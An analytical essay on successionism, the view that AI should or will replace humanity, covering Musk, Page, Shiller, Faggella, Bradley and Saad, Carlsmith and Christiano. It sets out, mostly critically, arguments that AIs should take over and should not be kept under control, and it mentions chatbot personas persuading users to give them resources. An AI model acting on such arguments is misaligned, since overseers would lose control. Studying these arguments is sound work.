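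Many people took Elon Musk's post as an endorsement of replacing humans. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines", and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) presented the post more mildly, as a new version of an old warning from a man who still worries about safety.

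The words allow either reading, because they cover what would count as success for a bootloader but not what happens to it afterwards. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, written before the October post, Ginevra Davis observes that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader, which just stops running because its work is done. She adds that being a bootloader needn't be bad, since people do it for each other all the time, as immigrants to America did for those who came after them. Her comparison returns to the descendants argument, though the immigrants' children were human.

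Musk later doubted, in an October 20 conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, that humans could keep control of AI far smarter than they are, and compared our future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. On December 1 an interviewer from *Tablet* magazine asked him directly about the bootloader idea. In the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he answers that digital intelligence will outgrow biological intelligence, perhaps millions of times over, but that humans shouldn't step aside for that reason. He argues that humans should remain as a safety net because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. His favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after humans and help them flourish.

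Together, these statements suggest that he expects AIs to end up in control and would like people to still exist when that happens. He may have been clarifying the October post or repairing the damage from it. Either way, a survey covering only "AI takeover" or only "extinction" would record just half of his opinion.

### Page and the charge of speciesism

Musk had defended humanity's survival much earlier, in a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. As Musk tells it in the *Tablet* interview, he said at his birthday party in Napa Valley that the future must contain humans and not only machine consciousness, and Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans. Vox dates the accusation to 2015. Musk says he asked Page whose side he was on, and that this was the last straw that led him to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

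Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, gives a fuller account of Page's view in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page regarded digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. The speciesism charge itself doesn't depend on evolution:

1. How much a being matters depends on what it can experience and do. Its species and the material it is made of are irrelevant.
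2. Digital minds could experience and do at least as much as humans.
3. Therefore it is a prejudice, like racism, to favour humans over digital minds because they are human.

Many people who care about animals already accept something like the first premise. The second is an open scientific and philosophical question. Even if both are true, they show only that digital minds would matter as much as we do, and two peoples can matter equally without either having to make way for the other. Musk's retort appealed to loyalty to one's own side, which doesn't require thinking that outsiders matter less.

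To justify replacing humans with AI, Page would also need to claim that minds of equal standing can substitute for one another, so that nothing important is lost when happier minds replace less happy ones. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for this claim.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics*, doesn't predict that AIs will take over. He argues that we should arrange for it. His argument has these steps:

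1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness, creativity and love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. So people will be able to create beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
4. Land, energy and materials are finite, and these beings would make better use of them than humans do.
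5. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
7. Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the resources.

Shiller devotes most of his philosophical argument to step 5, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't make small gains for ourselves if they reduce the well-being of future generations by far more. Burning fossil fuels for profit is wrong for this reason. Yet a different energy policy would lead different people to meet and have different children, so most of those who suffer from the warming would otherwise never have been born, and the policy hasn't made them worse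 off. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a future with less well-being.

Shiller thinks this reasoning commits us to more than avoiding harm. When our choices determine who exists, we don't make any particular person better or worse off. We choose between a population that fares better and one that fares worse, so a duty not to choose the worse is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the better. He also notes that almost any large policy does some harm in the far future, so a rule that counted harms and ignored benefits would forbid nearly all such policies.

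He proposes that humanity shrink generation by generation, without force or suicide, until the last people have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and allows that people may have a right to natural children, but he claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing". He would therefore welcome the peaceful replacement in the list of test outcomes, but nothing in the paper supports the violent one. In a footnote, he finds it about equally plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life to end the suffering of wild animals. Some readers will take that as a sign that one of his premises is wrong.

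One of the three objections Shiller answers is that imperfection makes lives deeper. He replies that designers could build in as much imperfection as is good for a being, and that it would be strange if evolution had given us exactly the right amount. He points out that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, not traits that made them happy. This is a problem for successionists who trust evolution to choose our heirs, because nothing would stop it from favouring survival over happiness in AIs too.

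Another objection is that we could perfect humans instead. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that were never designed for repair, and he adds that even perfect humans would need farmland. The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied than people, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He concedes that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

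His side gives up very little by making this concession. Suppose the Earth can support ten billion humans with a well-being of 50 each, or forty billion artificial beings with 90 each. The totals are 500 billion and 3,600 billion. Keeping a hundred million humans would use 1 percent of the resources and reduce the second total to 3,569 billion, a loss of less than 1 percent. If human survival has even slight value of its own, keeping some people is better by the same arithmetic that favours artificial beings. The argument is then mostly about the proportion of humans to artificial beings, and it does not require human extinction.

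Ruth should challenge step 6. Shiller treats our attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. But if people would be miserable to learn that they were among the last human generations, that misery would harm them whether or not the attachment is rational. The principle in step 5 applies only when the harm is comparatively small. Shiller can answer that a utopia lasting forever would outweigh any amount of sadness, but he would then be relying more on the size of the benefit and less on the transition being comfortable.

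Steps 1 and 2 also assume the power to give a mind whatever character one chooses, which AI developers don't have. Gaining it would mean solving a problem much like alignment, so the argument is no reason to feel reassured about AIs that companies build in a hurry and don't understand. Kulveit accuses successionists in general of confusing the claim that some form of succession may someday be desirable, which Shiller defends, with the claim that the forms we will get if we do nothing are good.

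Shiller invites readers who can't accept the conclusion to find a premise to reject. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one, which he calls very reasonable. But someone who objects only because they doubt machine consciousness might have to accept the conclusion after a scientific discovery. Readers could also say that something in humans is irreplaceable, although Shiller can't think what it would be, other than naturalness. Or they could hold that we owe future generations very little, a view he considers extreme.

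### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York gathering, would hand the future only to a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that it should take humanity's place. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told attendees that AI could remain a tool for people, Faggella called him brave, since most of them disagreed.

In his talk there, as Vox describes it, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. With his other writing, the argument comes to this:

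1. Consciousness, and the powers by which life sustains and extends itself, are the most precious things in the universe.
2. AI could carry them much further than humans can, into experiences and kinds of value that we can't imagine.
3. Whatever carries them best should have charge of the future.
4. Therefore people should build such an AI and let it take over.

Faggella thinks a successor must be conscious and able to keep creating new powers and new forms of value, beyond anything its makers gave it. He calls these powers "potentia", a term he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. It covers everything a living thing can use to keep itself going, from simple reflexes to human language to abilities that don't exist yet. He thinks potentia has been growing since life began, and that humans are one stage in its growth. The term is hard to define. Shapiro takes it to mean, as far as he can tell,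 "the spark of life".

Power is a strange measure of worth, because a dictator has more of it than a nurse, and an AI that turned galaxies into paperclips would have more than either. Requiring consciousness rules out a paperclip maker that feels nothing, but not one that enjoys making paperclips. Faggella could reply that such a machine wouldn't create new forms of value, but then his definition depends on what "value" means, which he still has to explain.

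Somebody would also have to check that a particular AI qualifies. Its abilities are easy to check because people can watch what it does. Consciousness is much harder, because an AI that has learned from human writing can talk movingly about its feelings whether or not it has any. Examiners also can't rely on how convincing the AI is. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, which nobody would want to run the future, already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A more capable system would be better at persuading people of its worth, whether or not it had any.

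Faggella's second premise makes this problem worse. He wants a mind "above man as man is above rodents". If much of its value lies in goods that humans can't grasp, humans can't test for that value, because any test they can apply will measure only the value they already understand.

A defender could suggest assessing AI successors in stages, with slightly better minds examining the next ones up. Kulveit more cautiously proposes improving humanity first and letting the improved humanity decide, since individual people could be much smarter and wiser than they are now, and humanity as a whole wiser still. Faggella could accept this without giving up his ideal, though the handover might be a long way off.

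Even someone who fully shares his values can gain a lot by waiting. Suppose the human future is worth 100, a future with conscious successors 200, and one with unconscious machines nothing. If there is a 60 percent chance that the available AI is conscious, replacing humanity today has an expected value of 120, compared with 100 for never replacing it. But if a reliable test for consciousness will arrive later, waiting for it and replacing humanity only if the AI passes has an expected value of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160. Replacing humanity today is then the better choice only if the delay would reduce that 160 by more than 40, or a quarter.

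A worthy successor could also be a civilisation rather than a single machine. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, gave its episode with Carlsmith, *Joe Carlsmith*, the subtitle "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the 'Successor'". People could belong to a civilisation like that, and Omar and Lena might both welcome it as long as the AIs didn't rule it.

### Conscious AIs and subordination

According to Vox, successionists also think it wrong to keep AIs down, or even to align them with human values, if the AIs could become our moral superiors. A version of this worry doesn't require them to be superior at all:

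1. Some future AIs may be conscious, or have interests of their own for some other reason.
2. Making such AIs safe and obedient would seriously wrong them.
3. Therefore people shouldn't keep them under control.
4. Therefore people should let them take over.

The second premise has careful defenders. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, tell the story of Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. A company called OpenMind builds her around 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts her by trial and error. For the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, her mind is too disordered to do useful work, and for part of that time her mental state resembles dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, safety rules require OpenMind to test her in a secure virtual environment.

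Confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals are ordinary tools of AI safety. Most people would be outraged if a company did these things to a human. Bradley and Saad describe ten kinds of wrong that aligning a being like Emma could easily involve, including wrongful destruction, systematic deception and the infliction of suffering. They argue that the same concerns apply to advanced successors of today's language models. They don't think ethical alignment is impossible, and they hope their argument will encourage researchers to find a way.

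But Bradley and Saad don't take the third or fourth step. If aligning such minds would wrong them, and leaving them unaligned would endanger humanity, we can still choose not to create them. Bradley and Saad therefore want to delay such systems until someone resolves the ethical problems, and they say their argument isn't a case for creating wholly unaligned ones. A successionist may object that delay is unrealistic, and they concede that the chance to avoid creating such minds may be fleeting. Even so, freeing someone is different from putting them in charge. A country that has imprisoned an innocent woman owes her freedom and probably compensation, but it doesn't have to make her president.

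Handing over the Earth to AIs also requires more evidence than treating them kindly. Bradley and Saad say an AI merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. That standard makes sense for deciding whether to avoid cruelty, because an unnecessary kindness usually requires little sacrifice, but it would be reckless for deciding whether to hand over the Earth. A 5 percent chance that a machine feels pain may be a good reason not to torment it, but it leaves a 95 percent chance that a world containing only such machines would have nobody in it.

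### Why the idea might spread

Most people who encounter these arguments reject them, but the idea has supporters in the AI industry, which could act on it. Kulveit's explanation is that people who build advanced AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Many are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, frightened of extinction, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. These tensions are painful, so ideas that relieve them have an advantage. On this account, believing that replacement is humanity's glorious next step lets builders see themselves as heroes and the future as bright.

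Kulveit thinks such an ideology could arise without anyone designing it. People combine and alter the ideas around them, such as guilt about the environment, the fight against prejudice and faith in progress, and comforting combinations tend to spread. He acknowledges that most people in the field reassure themselves in more ordinary ways, such as thinking that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to get there first. He expects the pressure to be greatest on people close to the development of advanced AI.

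A survey could test that last expectation, but he offers none. The guest list in New York is no substitute, since an invitation-only meeting about worthy successors would attract sympathisers from any industry. Moravec complicates the hypothesis, because he was proud of his mechanical descendants in 1987, when nobody was close to building them. The hypothesis could still explain why an old idea is catching on now.

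Kulveit says he will leave aside whether successionist views are true, though he also calls them "false and dangerous" and lists counterarguments in an appendix. A commenter on the essay objected that writers should not psychologise opponents before answering them, and that much the same essay could be written about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas about doom.

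A belief can be true even if someone holds it for an embarrassing reason. A mathematician may be convinced of a theorem because she doesn't want to have wasted three years on it, but whether it holds depends on the proof. Similarly, Shiller's principle about future generations is no weaker if some of his readers accept it because it comforts them. But Kulveit's hypothesis, if it is right, does make other people's agreement weaker evidence. If AI researchers would have come to like succession whether or not it was good, the fact that some of them like it is very little evidence of its merits.

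## The case for counting human replacement as a loss

Ruth could grant that AI successors would be conscious, kind and happier than people have ever been, as Omar hopes, and still count the end of humanity as a loss. Her objection would then have to rest on something other than the quality of the AIs' lives, such as what happens to people alive during the change, a preference for her own kind, the value of keeping what already exists, projects that need humans to continue them, or nobody having had the right to decide. People tend to treat these objections as one, but they apply to different futures, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

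### Harm to people alive at the time

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks what would be wrong with human extinction under contractualism, the view that an act is wrong, roughly, if the person doing it could not justify it to everyone it affects. She considers four reasons: extinction would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. On this view a complaint has to come from somebody, so a person who never exists has no standpoint from which to complain.

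By this standard, violent replacement is about as wrong as an act can be. Eight billion people could object, and the happiness of later AIs would not justify it to any of them. People would have much smaller complaints about peaceful replacement. Some of the last people would have wanted grandchildren, and others would grow old in emptying towns or watch a church they had served all their lives lose its last members. But those who freely chose not to have children would have accepted much of this.

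Peaceful replacement would also have to be slow. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to shrink to one. Even if births stopped tomorrow, hundreds of millions of old people would probably still be alive in 2100. So falling birth rates could hardly bring about complete replacement by 2100, to which Ruth and Omar each gave 30 percent. Unless nearly everyone uploads their minds, most of that 30 percent has to come from futures in which something kills a great many people, which makes Omar's zero harder to defend.

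Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, question the contractualist assumption that merely possible people have no claims on us. They are replying to Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who share this assumption and deny that preventing happy people from being born makes extinction wrong. If possible people do have claims, extinction could wrong a vast number of them. But possible AIs would presumably have claims too, and Shiller expects them to have better lives than humans. The reply therefore strengthens the case against an empty universe but gives little reason to prefer humans to AI successors.

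### Preferring one's own kind

Some people oppose replacement without claiming that humans have special worth. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that only biological humans could satisfy, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder, happier people. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a good AI successor, but she rejects the idea that people should choose extinction because the successor would be better.

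Her preference allows for a lot of change. She accepts very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, and she compares this to our evolution from chimps. She contrasts it with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She might accept a sped-up simulation of her uploaded family's evolution if every generation in it really lived, because she values her children whether or not they have children of their own. So she could welcome some digital minds derived from humans and still reject replacement by AIs without human ancestors.

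The philosopher Bernard Williams gave this kind of partiality its best-known defence in a lecture and essay called "The Human Prejudice". In the University of Oregon's notice for the lecture, he says that critics who liken a preference for humans to racism or sexism have a "deep misconception" and are projecting human attitudes onto the universe. They seem to picture an observer outside all species, for whom humans are one kind of creature among many. Williams thinks there is no such observer, and so no cosmic ranking of humans, high or low, that people who care about humanity are getting wrong.

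In the Vox report on the New York gathering, the journalist Sigal Samuel makes the same point against successionists, who propose that humans give way to a more valuable species. She asks to whom that species would be more valuable. Value is always value to someone, she writes, and "we're valuable to us".

A successionist can answer that the AIs would be valuable to themselves, and that once humans were gone nobody would be left to miss them. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith observes that almost anyone who comes into existence is glad that the process that made them didn't aim at someone with different values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too, so the successors' satisfaction is poor evidence that replacing humans was good. People deciding what to create have to use the values they have now. Omar is one of those people, and he values conscious AIs,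 so Samuel's principle brings the decision back to human beings without telling them what to do when they disagree.

A racist could make a similar argument, since he too prefers his own kind, feels that the preference is inborn and finds his people valuable to him. Panickssery calls her preference "hardwired", and a commenter on her essay replies that they have a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose them, which they work hard to suppress. The commenter is right that an instinct needs further endorsement before it can justify anything.

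Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, distinguishes preferring humans from preferring one's own race. Racists usually justify their preference with false claims that the other group is stupid or dishonest, whereas "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. This difference is a weak defence on its own, because a racist who dropped the false claims but kept the preference would still be objectionable.

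A better test is what each preference leads people to do. Racism deprives existing people of jobs, votes and safety, while declining to build a successor deprives no one, because the successor doesn't exist yet. Panickssery also wants everyone to have the right to prefer their own family, and she expects most people to share her wish that the species continue. She is like the last speakers of a language, who can want their grandchildren to learn it without thinking it better than other languages. But that wish doesn't give them the right to make other people's grandchildren learn it, or excuse mistreating newcomers who speak another language. Similarly, partiality can justify refusing to build a successor, and mourning if one takes over, but it is a much weaker justification for cruelty to conscious AIs once they exist.

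Williams ends with a harder case, in which benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand our history conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who finds no error in their reasoning could still resist them, and Williams thinks the remaining question for anyone tempted to help the aliens is "Which side are you on?" Musk asked Page much the same question. The weakness of this appeal to loyalty is that soldiers in unjust armies also have a side, so loyalty needs some limit. Williams's case makes it plausible that this limit falls well short of requiring people to cooperate in their own removal.

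In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns draws on Williams to defend including human bodies in the definition of humanity, and she concludes that a future of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction. Most people wouldn't go that far, and Ruth doesn't have to either. A mother who would never swap her daughter for another child can still be glad, if her daughter dies, that other children are alive.

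### Keeping what already has value

Ruth could also argue that humanity is valuable and already here. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He has no quarrel with improvement as such. He objects to treating a valuable thing as a mere container. In a passage that Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes, a person happily gives up a fine statue for a slightly better one that can only be made by destroying it. That person, Cohen thinks, has valued the statue only for the beauty it held. Applied to humanity, the argument would go like this:

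1. Humanity is valuable for its own sake, and not just for the happiness or knowledge it produces.
2. Valuing something for its own sake means caring about that thing, and not just about the amount of value it contains.
3. Someone who would swap it for anything slightly better cares only about the amount.
4. Therefore we have a reason to keep humanity even if a slightly better civilisation could take its place.

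The argument gives us a reason to keep humanity, but it doesn't establish how strong that reason is, and other reasons can outweigh it. A 20 percent premium on keeping humanity, for example, would rule out replacing us with a civilisation that is 10 percent better, but not with one that is ten times better, which is the kind Shiller promises. Cohen's bias is therefore a good answer to someone who would replace humanity for a small gain, but a much weaker one to someone who expects a utopia.

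Nebel doubts that Cohen has shown even this much. If someone loses a dress they treasure because it belonged to Princess Diana, but gains another of her dresses that they treasure equally, it isn't obvious that they should regret the exchange more than if the dresses had been merely useful. Sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements are valuable too, yet nobody has reason to preserve them for as long as possible. Cohen's principle also has trouble with restoration, because it favours whatever exists now. If a forgery of a lost book by Aristotle had some value of its own, the principle would give us a reason to keep the forgery but none to recover the original. Likewise, if AIs had already replaced humans, the principle would provide a reason to preserve the AIs but none to bring humans back.

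Nebel proposes instead that we have reason to preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when, and because, preserving it is good for it. This applies easily to people, who are usually better off living longer, and it explains well why killing them to make room for happier AIs is wrong. But a peaceful replacement doesn't shorten anyone's life, so the argument applies there only if humanity itself can fare well or badly, apart from how its members fare. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems and friendships can, though he doesn't insist on it.

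Even then, some things have a proper end. Stopping a concert halfway harms the performance, but extending it past the last note doesn't improve it. A successionist could say that humanity is like an opening movement and that the AIs play the rest. Ruth can reply that nobody composed humanity, so no score determines when it is finished. Humanity is more like a friendship, which may have no natural end.

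Two other philosophers explain Cohen's examples in ways that would weaken the case for humanity. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can explain many of the examples by counting an object's historical significance as part of its value. Humanity has great historical significance, but on this view enough happiness could outweigh it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, grounds the bias in people's attachments, which are painful to sever. On that account, if the last generations of humans no longer minded being replaced, there would be much less reason to keep humanity going.

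### Heirs for unfinished projects

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks people need future generations more than they realise. In his best-known thought experiment, you will live out your natural life, but you learn that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In another, nobody dies early, but humanity has become infertile. In either case, he argues, many activities, such as looking for a cancer cure that may take another century, would seem much less worthwhile. Altshuler (2020) explains in *The Significance of Future Generations* that, on Scheffler's argument, much of what we value today depends on a background confidence that humanity will survive us.

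The infertile world resembles peaceful replacement, except that peaceful replacement leaves AI heirs. Whether those heirs could stand in for human ones depends on the project. They would be no use to a cancer researcher, whose work needs patients with human bodies. A mathematician who wants someone to finish a theory might welcome them. A composer needs listeners whom music can move, so conscious AIs with something like human feelings could serve, but machines without experience could not. A rabbi who teaches children a tradition may need Jewish heirs to carry it on.

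Scheffler's own view is hard to extend to AIs. In a passage quoted by Crocker (2021), he says that what matters to us is a continuing chain of human beings "causally related in familiar ways" to those before and after them. AIs trained on human writing are causally related to us, but hardly in a familiar way. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) adds that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from our existing attachments and our wish to preserve what we value, rather than from a duty to promote the good.

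But attachments change. According to Nebel, Scheffler holds that people can only be attached to things they are acquainted with, which rules out attachment to AIs that don't exist yet. People born in 2150 might grow up with AI friends and teachers and regard them as family. A commenter on Panickssery's essay would want to meet any successor before accepting it, and to feel the joy that comes from watching a young human play and learn. Scheffler's argument is therefore strongest against replacement in the near future by unfamiliar AIs, and it could become much weaker if humans and AIs live together for a few centuries.

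The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour hastening the species' end eventually, which would leave our descendants with a possibly tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. Someone who focuses on total welfare might think the conflict has already arrived. In a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves points out that the future could contain so much welfare that making all future people worse off by 0.00001 percent would be roughly as bad, in welfare terms, as wiping out a tenth of the population over the next century. By the same arithmetic, successors who were happier than humans by that fraction would outweigh an enormous amount of present attachment. Scheffler can reply that the cancer researcher never agreed to treat her life's work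 as negligible, and the calculation will persuade only people who already think that welfare adds up in this way.

### Who may decide

Someone who expects replacement to turn out well can still object to anyone bringing it about. Ending humanity is irreversible and affects everyone, including people who have never heard the arguments for it, and no company or government has a mandate to do it. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. Similarly, a company that replaced humanity without asking would wrong people even if its AIs flourished.

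The peaceful case is awkward for this argument because nobody needs permission to stay childless. If everyone did so, humanity would end without anyone exceeding their rights. Preventing that would mean forcing people to have children, and nobody has the authority to do that on everyone's behalf either. Requiring unanimity wouldn't solve this, because a single objector could then veto any decision about the species, including a decision to continue it.

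A more workable standard is that nobody may take away other people's option of continuing the human line. People could remain childless, but anyone who wanted human children could have them, with enough land and income to raise them. Under this rule humanity would probably never die out by choice. If only 1 percent of people and their descendants had enough children to replace themselves, there would still be about 80 million humans.

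A complete replacement that looked voluntary would therefore deserve some suspicion. Perhaps AIs had gradually bought up the land through legal sales until families could no longer afford to live anywhere. A majority might also take away the option of having unenhanced children. One commenter on Panickssery's essay suggests that most people could decide, after reflection, that creating such a child is a form of abuse. A democratic vote to ban it would have more legitimacy than a company's decision, but it would still end the family lines of parents in the minority.

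### Carlsmith on fairness and attachment

Conscious AIs, once they exist, might also have a claim to be consulted. In his ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another and share power. He tries to take the AIs' claim seriously without asking humans to give up their loyalty to one another.

Carlsmith's series responds to an outlook he calls "deep atheism" and associates mainly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear of misaligned AI. In a lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith (2024) explained it as a mistrust of both nature and intelligence. On this view, no benevolent power steers the universe, and a mind doesn't come to care about human flourishing just by getting smarter, as a chess program that improves only gets better at chess. A good future then seems to require that someone with the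 right values controls it. But this reasoning applies to people too. If small differences in values become huge when a superintelligence pursues them to the limit, you should also fear a superintelligent version of your best friend or your mother. Taken far enough, the argument for keeping power from AIs also supports keeping it from everyone except yourself.

The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an alien group out of something like tribal hostility. He expects AIs to resemble us because their makers will design them to fill human roles, and he expects human values to drift far from ours even without AI. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for the resemblance, and he sees nothing bigoted in fearing someone who might murder your children. The drift troubles him more, because if distant human descendants would have values as foreign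 to us as an AI's, preferring humans to AIs starts to look arbitrary. Anyone who wants to steer the values of AIs would also have a similar reason to steer those of future people. He thinks people should feel some discomfort about both kinds of control, though he doesn't regard choosing who will exist as brainwashing. For example, diverting a rolling boulder from a button that would create Sally to one that would create Bill doesn't brainwash Sally.

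In *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after the paperclip-making AI of the thought experiments, Carlsmith looks for guidance in the ordinary rules by which people with different values share a society. He imagines a growing community of humans whose one odd wish is to spend their own money on making paperclips. They are honest, peaceful, law-abiding and unusually productive, and through fair trade and legal influence they become more powerful than all other groups combined. They never harm anyone, and everyone else keeps an ample share of resources by today's standards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

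Carlsmith calls this a catastrophic waste of potential, but he thinks it differs greatly from a group killing everyone else and taking their property. The killers are aggressors whose victims may use force against them, while the paperclip enthusiasts are competitors whose strange taste doesn't justify violence against them. Someone who objects to both futures because "the AIs had the wrong values" overlooks this difference.

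Carlsmith applies the same rules to AIs. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, programmers build a superintelligence that will act on the wishes people would have if they were better informed and wiser, and must choose whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky includes all of humanity, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith thinks that if intelligent AIs with moral standing share the world by then, fairness plausibly requires including them too. Leaving them out because they aren't human would be speciesism, and if having different values were a reason to leave them out, it would also be a reason to leave out many humans.

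None of this commits him to replacement. He uses "niceness" to mean giving some weight to what others want because they want it. Humans don't want to die or disappear, so any nice AI has a reason to leave them room. He praises a form of humanism in his summary of the last essay, and he separates trusting the world from loving it or being loyal to it. Ruth could accept his rules and stay just as attached to humanity. She would have to give conscious AIs a share of the future, and they would have to leave a share for her descendants.

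### Five objections, seven outcomes

The table shows how far each objection applies to the seven test outcomes. "Heirs" refers to Scheffler's argument about projects, and "existing value" refers to Cohen's argument about keeping what we have. Nearly every objection applies most strongly to violent replacement. Replacement by machines without experience faces a further objection that even Omar would make, because nobody would be there to enjoy the future. A claim that replacement is bad is clearer when it specifies which objection it relies on.

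| Outcome | Harm to the living | Own kind | Existing value | Heirs | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human control | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Handover with survivors | Slight, if plans suffer | No | Only for self-government | No | Only for people who objected |
| 3. Takeover with survivors | Some, if plans suffer | No | Only for self-government | Only for projects that need human control | Yes |
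| 4. Peaceful replacement by conscious AI | Slight | Yes | Yes, if humanity has value beyond its members | Depends on the project | Only if someone removed the option of continuing |
| 5. Violent replacement by conscious AI | Very great | Yes | Yes | Depends on the project | Yes |
| 6. Replacement by machines without experience | Very great if machines killed people, otherwise slight | Yes | Yes | Yes, for nearly all projects | Yes if machines killed people, otherwise as in 4 |
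| 7. Digital minds derived from humans | Slight, unless copying kills the original person | Depends on whether copies are "our kind" | Partly, since bodies are lost | Mostly no | Only for people who refused copying and lost the option of continuing |

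## How much value AI successors with other goals might create

Omar accepts conscious AI successors in principle, but he still needs an estimate of how good the likely ones would be, because a company racing to finish a product might build something very unlike the heirs he imagines. Let s be the value of a future run by unaligned AI divided by the value of a good future that humans direct. If s is 1, the two futures are equally valuable, and if it is 0, the AIs' future is worth no more than an empty universe. It could be above 1 if AIs did better than people, or negative if their future held more misery than happiness. Pressman's 70 percent is an estimate of s for AIs with something like human temperament.

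Like any verdict, s depends on who is scoring. It measures total value over the whole future, so it leaves out objections like Ruth's, which don't depend on the total.

### Christiano on good successors

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see inherit the universe. He focused mainly on what they would do with the other stars and galaxies, and set aside what would happen to people on Earth. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned future is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the value of a good successor's future, s, must be at least 0.9.

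His guess for unaligned AI in general was much lower. He thought the AI's own flourishing might make up for about 25 percent of the value that people would lose by failing to align it, but that he could revise this figure to zero or to above 90 percent after more thought.

Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Instead of AIs spreading through space and making their own strange kind of art, we can imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same to maximise its own strange kind of profit. He doesn't think either comparison is accurate, so we can't use either to decide whether the AIs' future would be good.

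He also worries that compassionate people will confuse the claim that we should care about an AI's welfare with the claim that we should be happy with whatever it does. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. Developers will be able to make AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy, and if the automated PepsiCo seemed more human than humans do, anyone who doubted its worth would look like a monster.

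Christiano also rejects the view, common among alignment researchers, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He starts from the golden rule. He would be uneasy if humans ruined the people of Alpha Centauri for their own benefit, even if the Centaurians could never retaliate, because he wouldn't want them to do the same to us. Unaligned AIs may be in a similar position, since we have power over them only because we got here first.

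To develop this thought, he imagines a wildly impractical way of building AI. People simulate the Earth, restarting as needed, until evolution inside the simulation produces an intelligent civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, its creators show it the real world and hand over control. Nobody has designed the simulated people to want what we want, so they are unaligned. But they might think a thousand times faster than we do, and an ecological disaster couldn't starve them. They would also find it easier to align any AI they built, because it wouldn't think so much faster than its makers.

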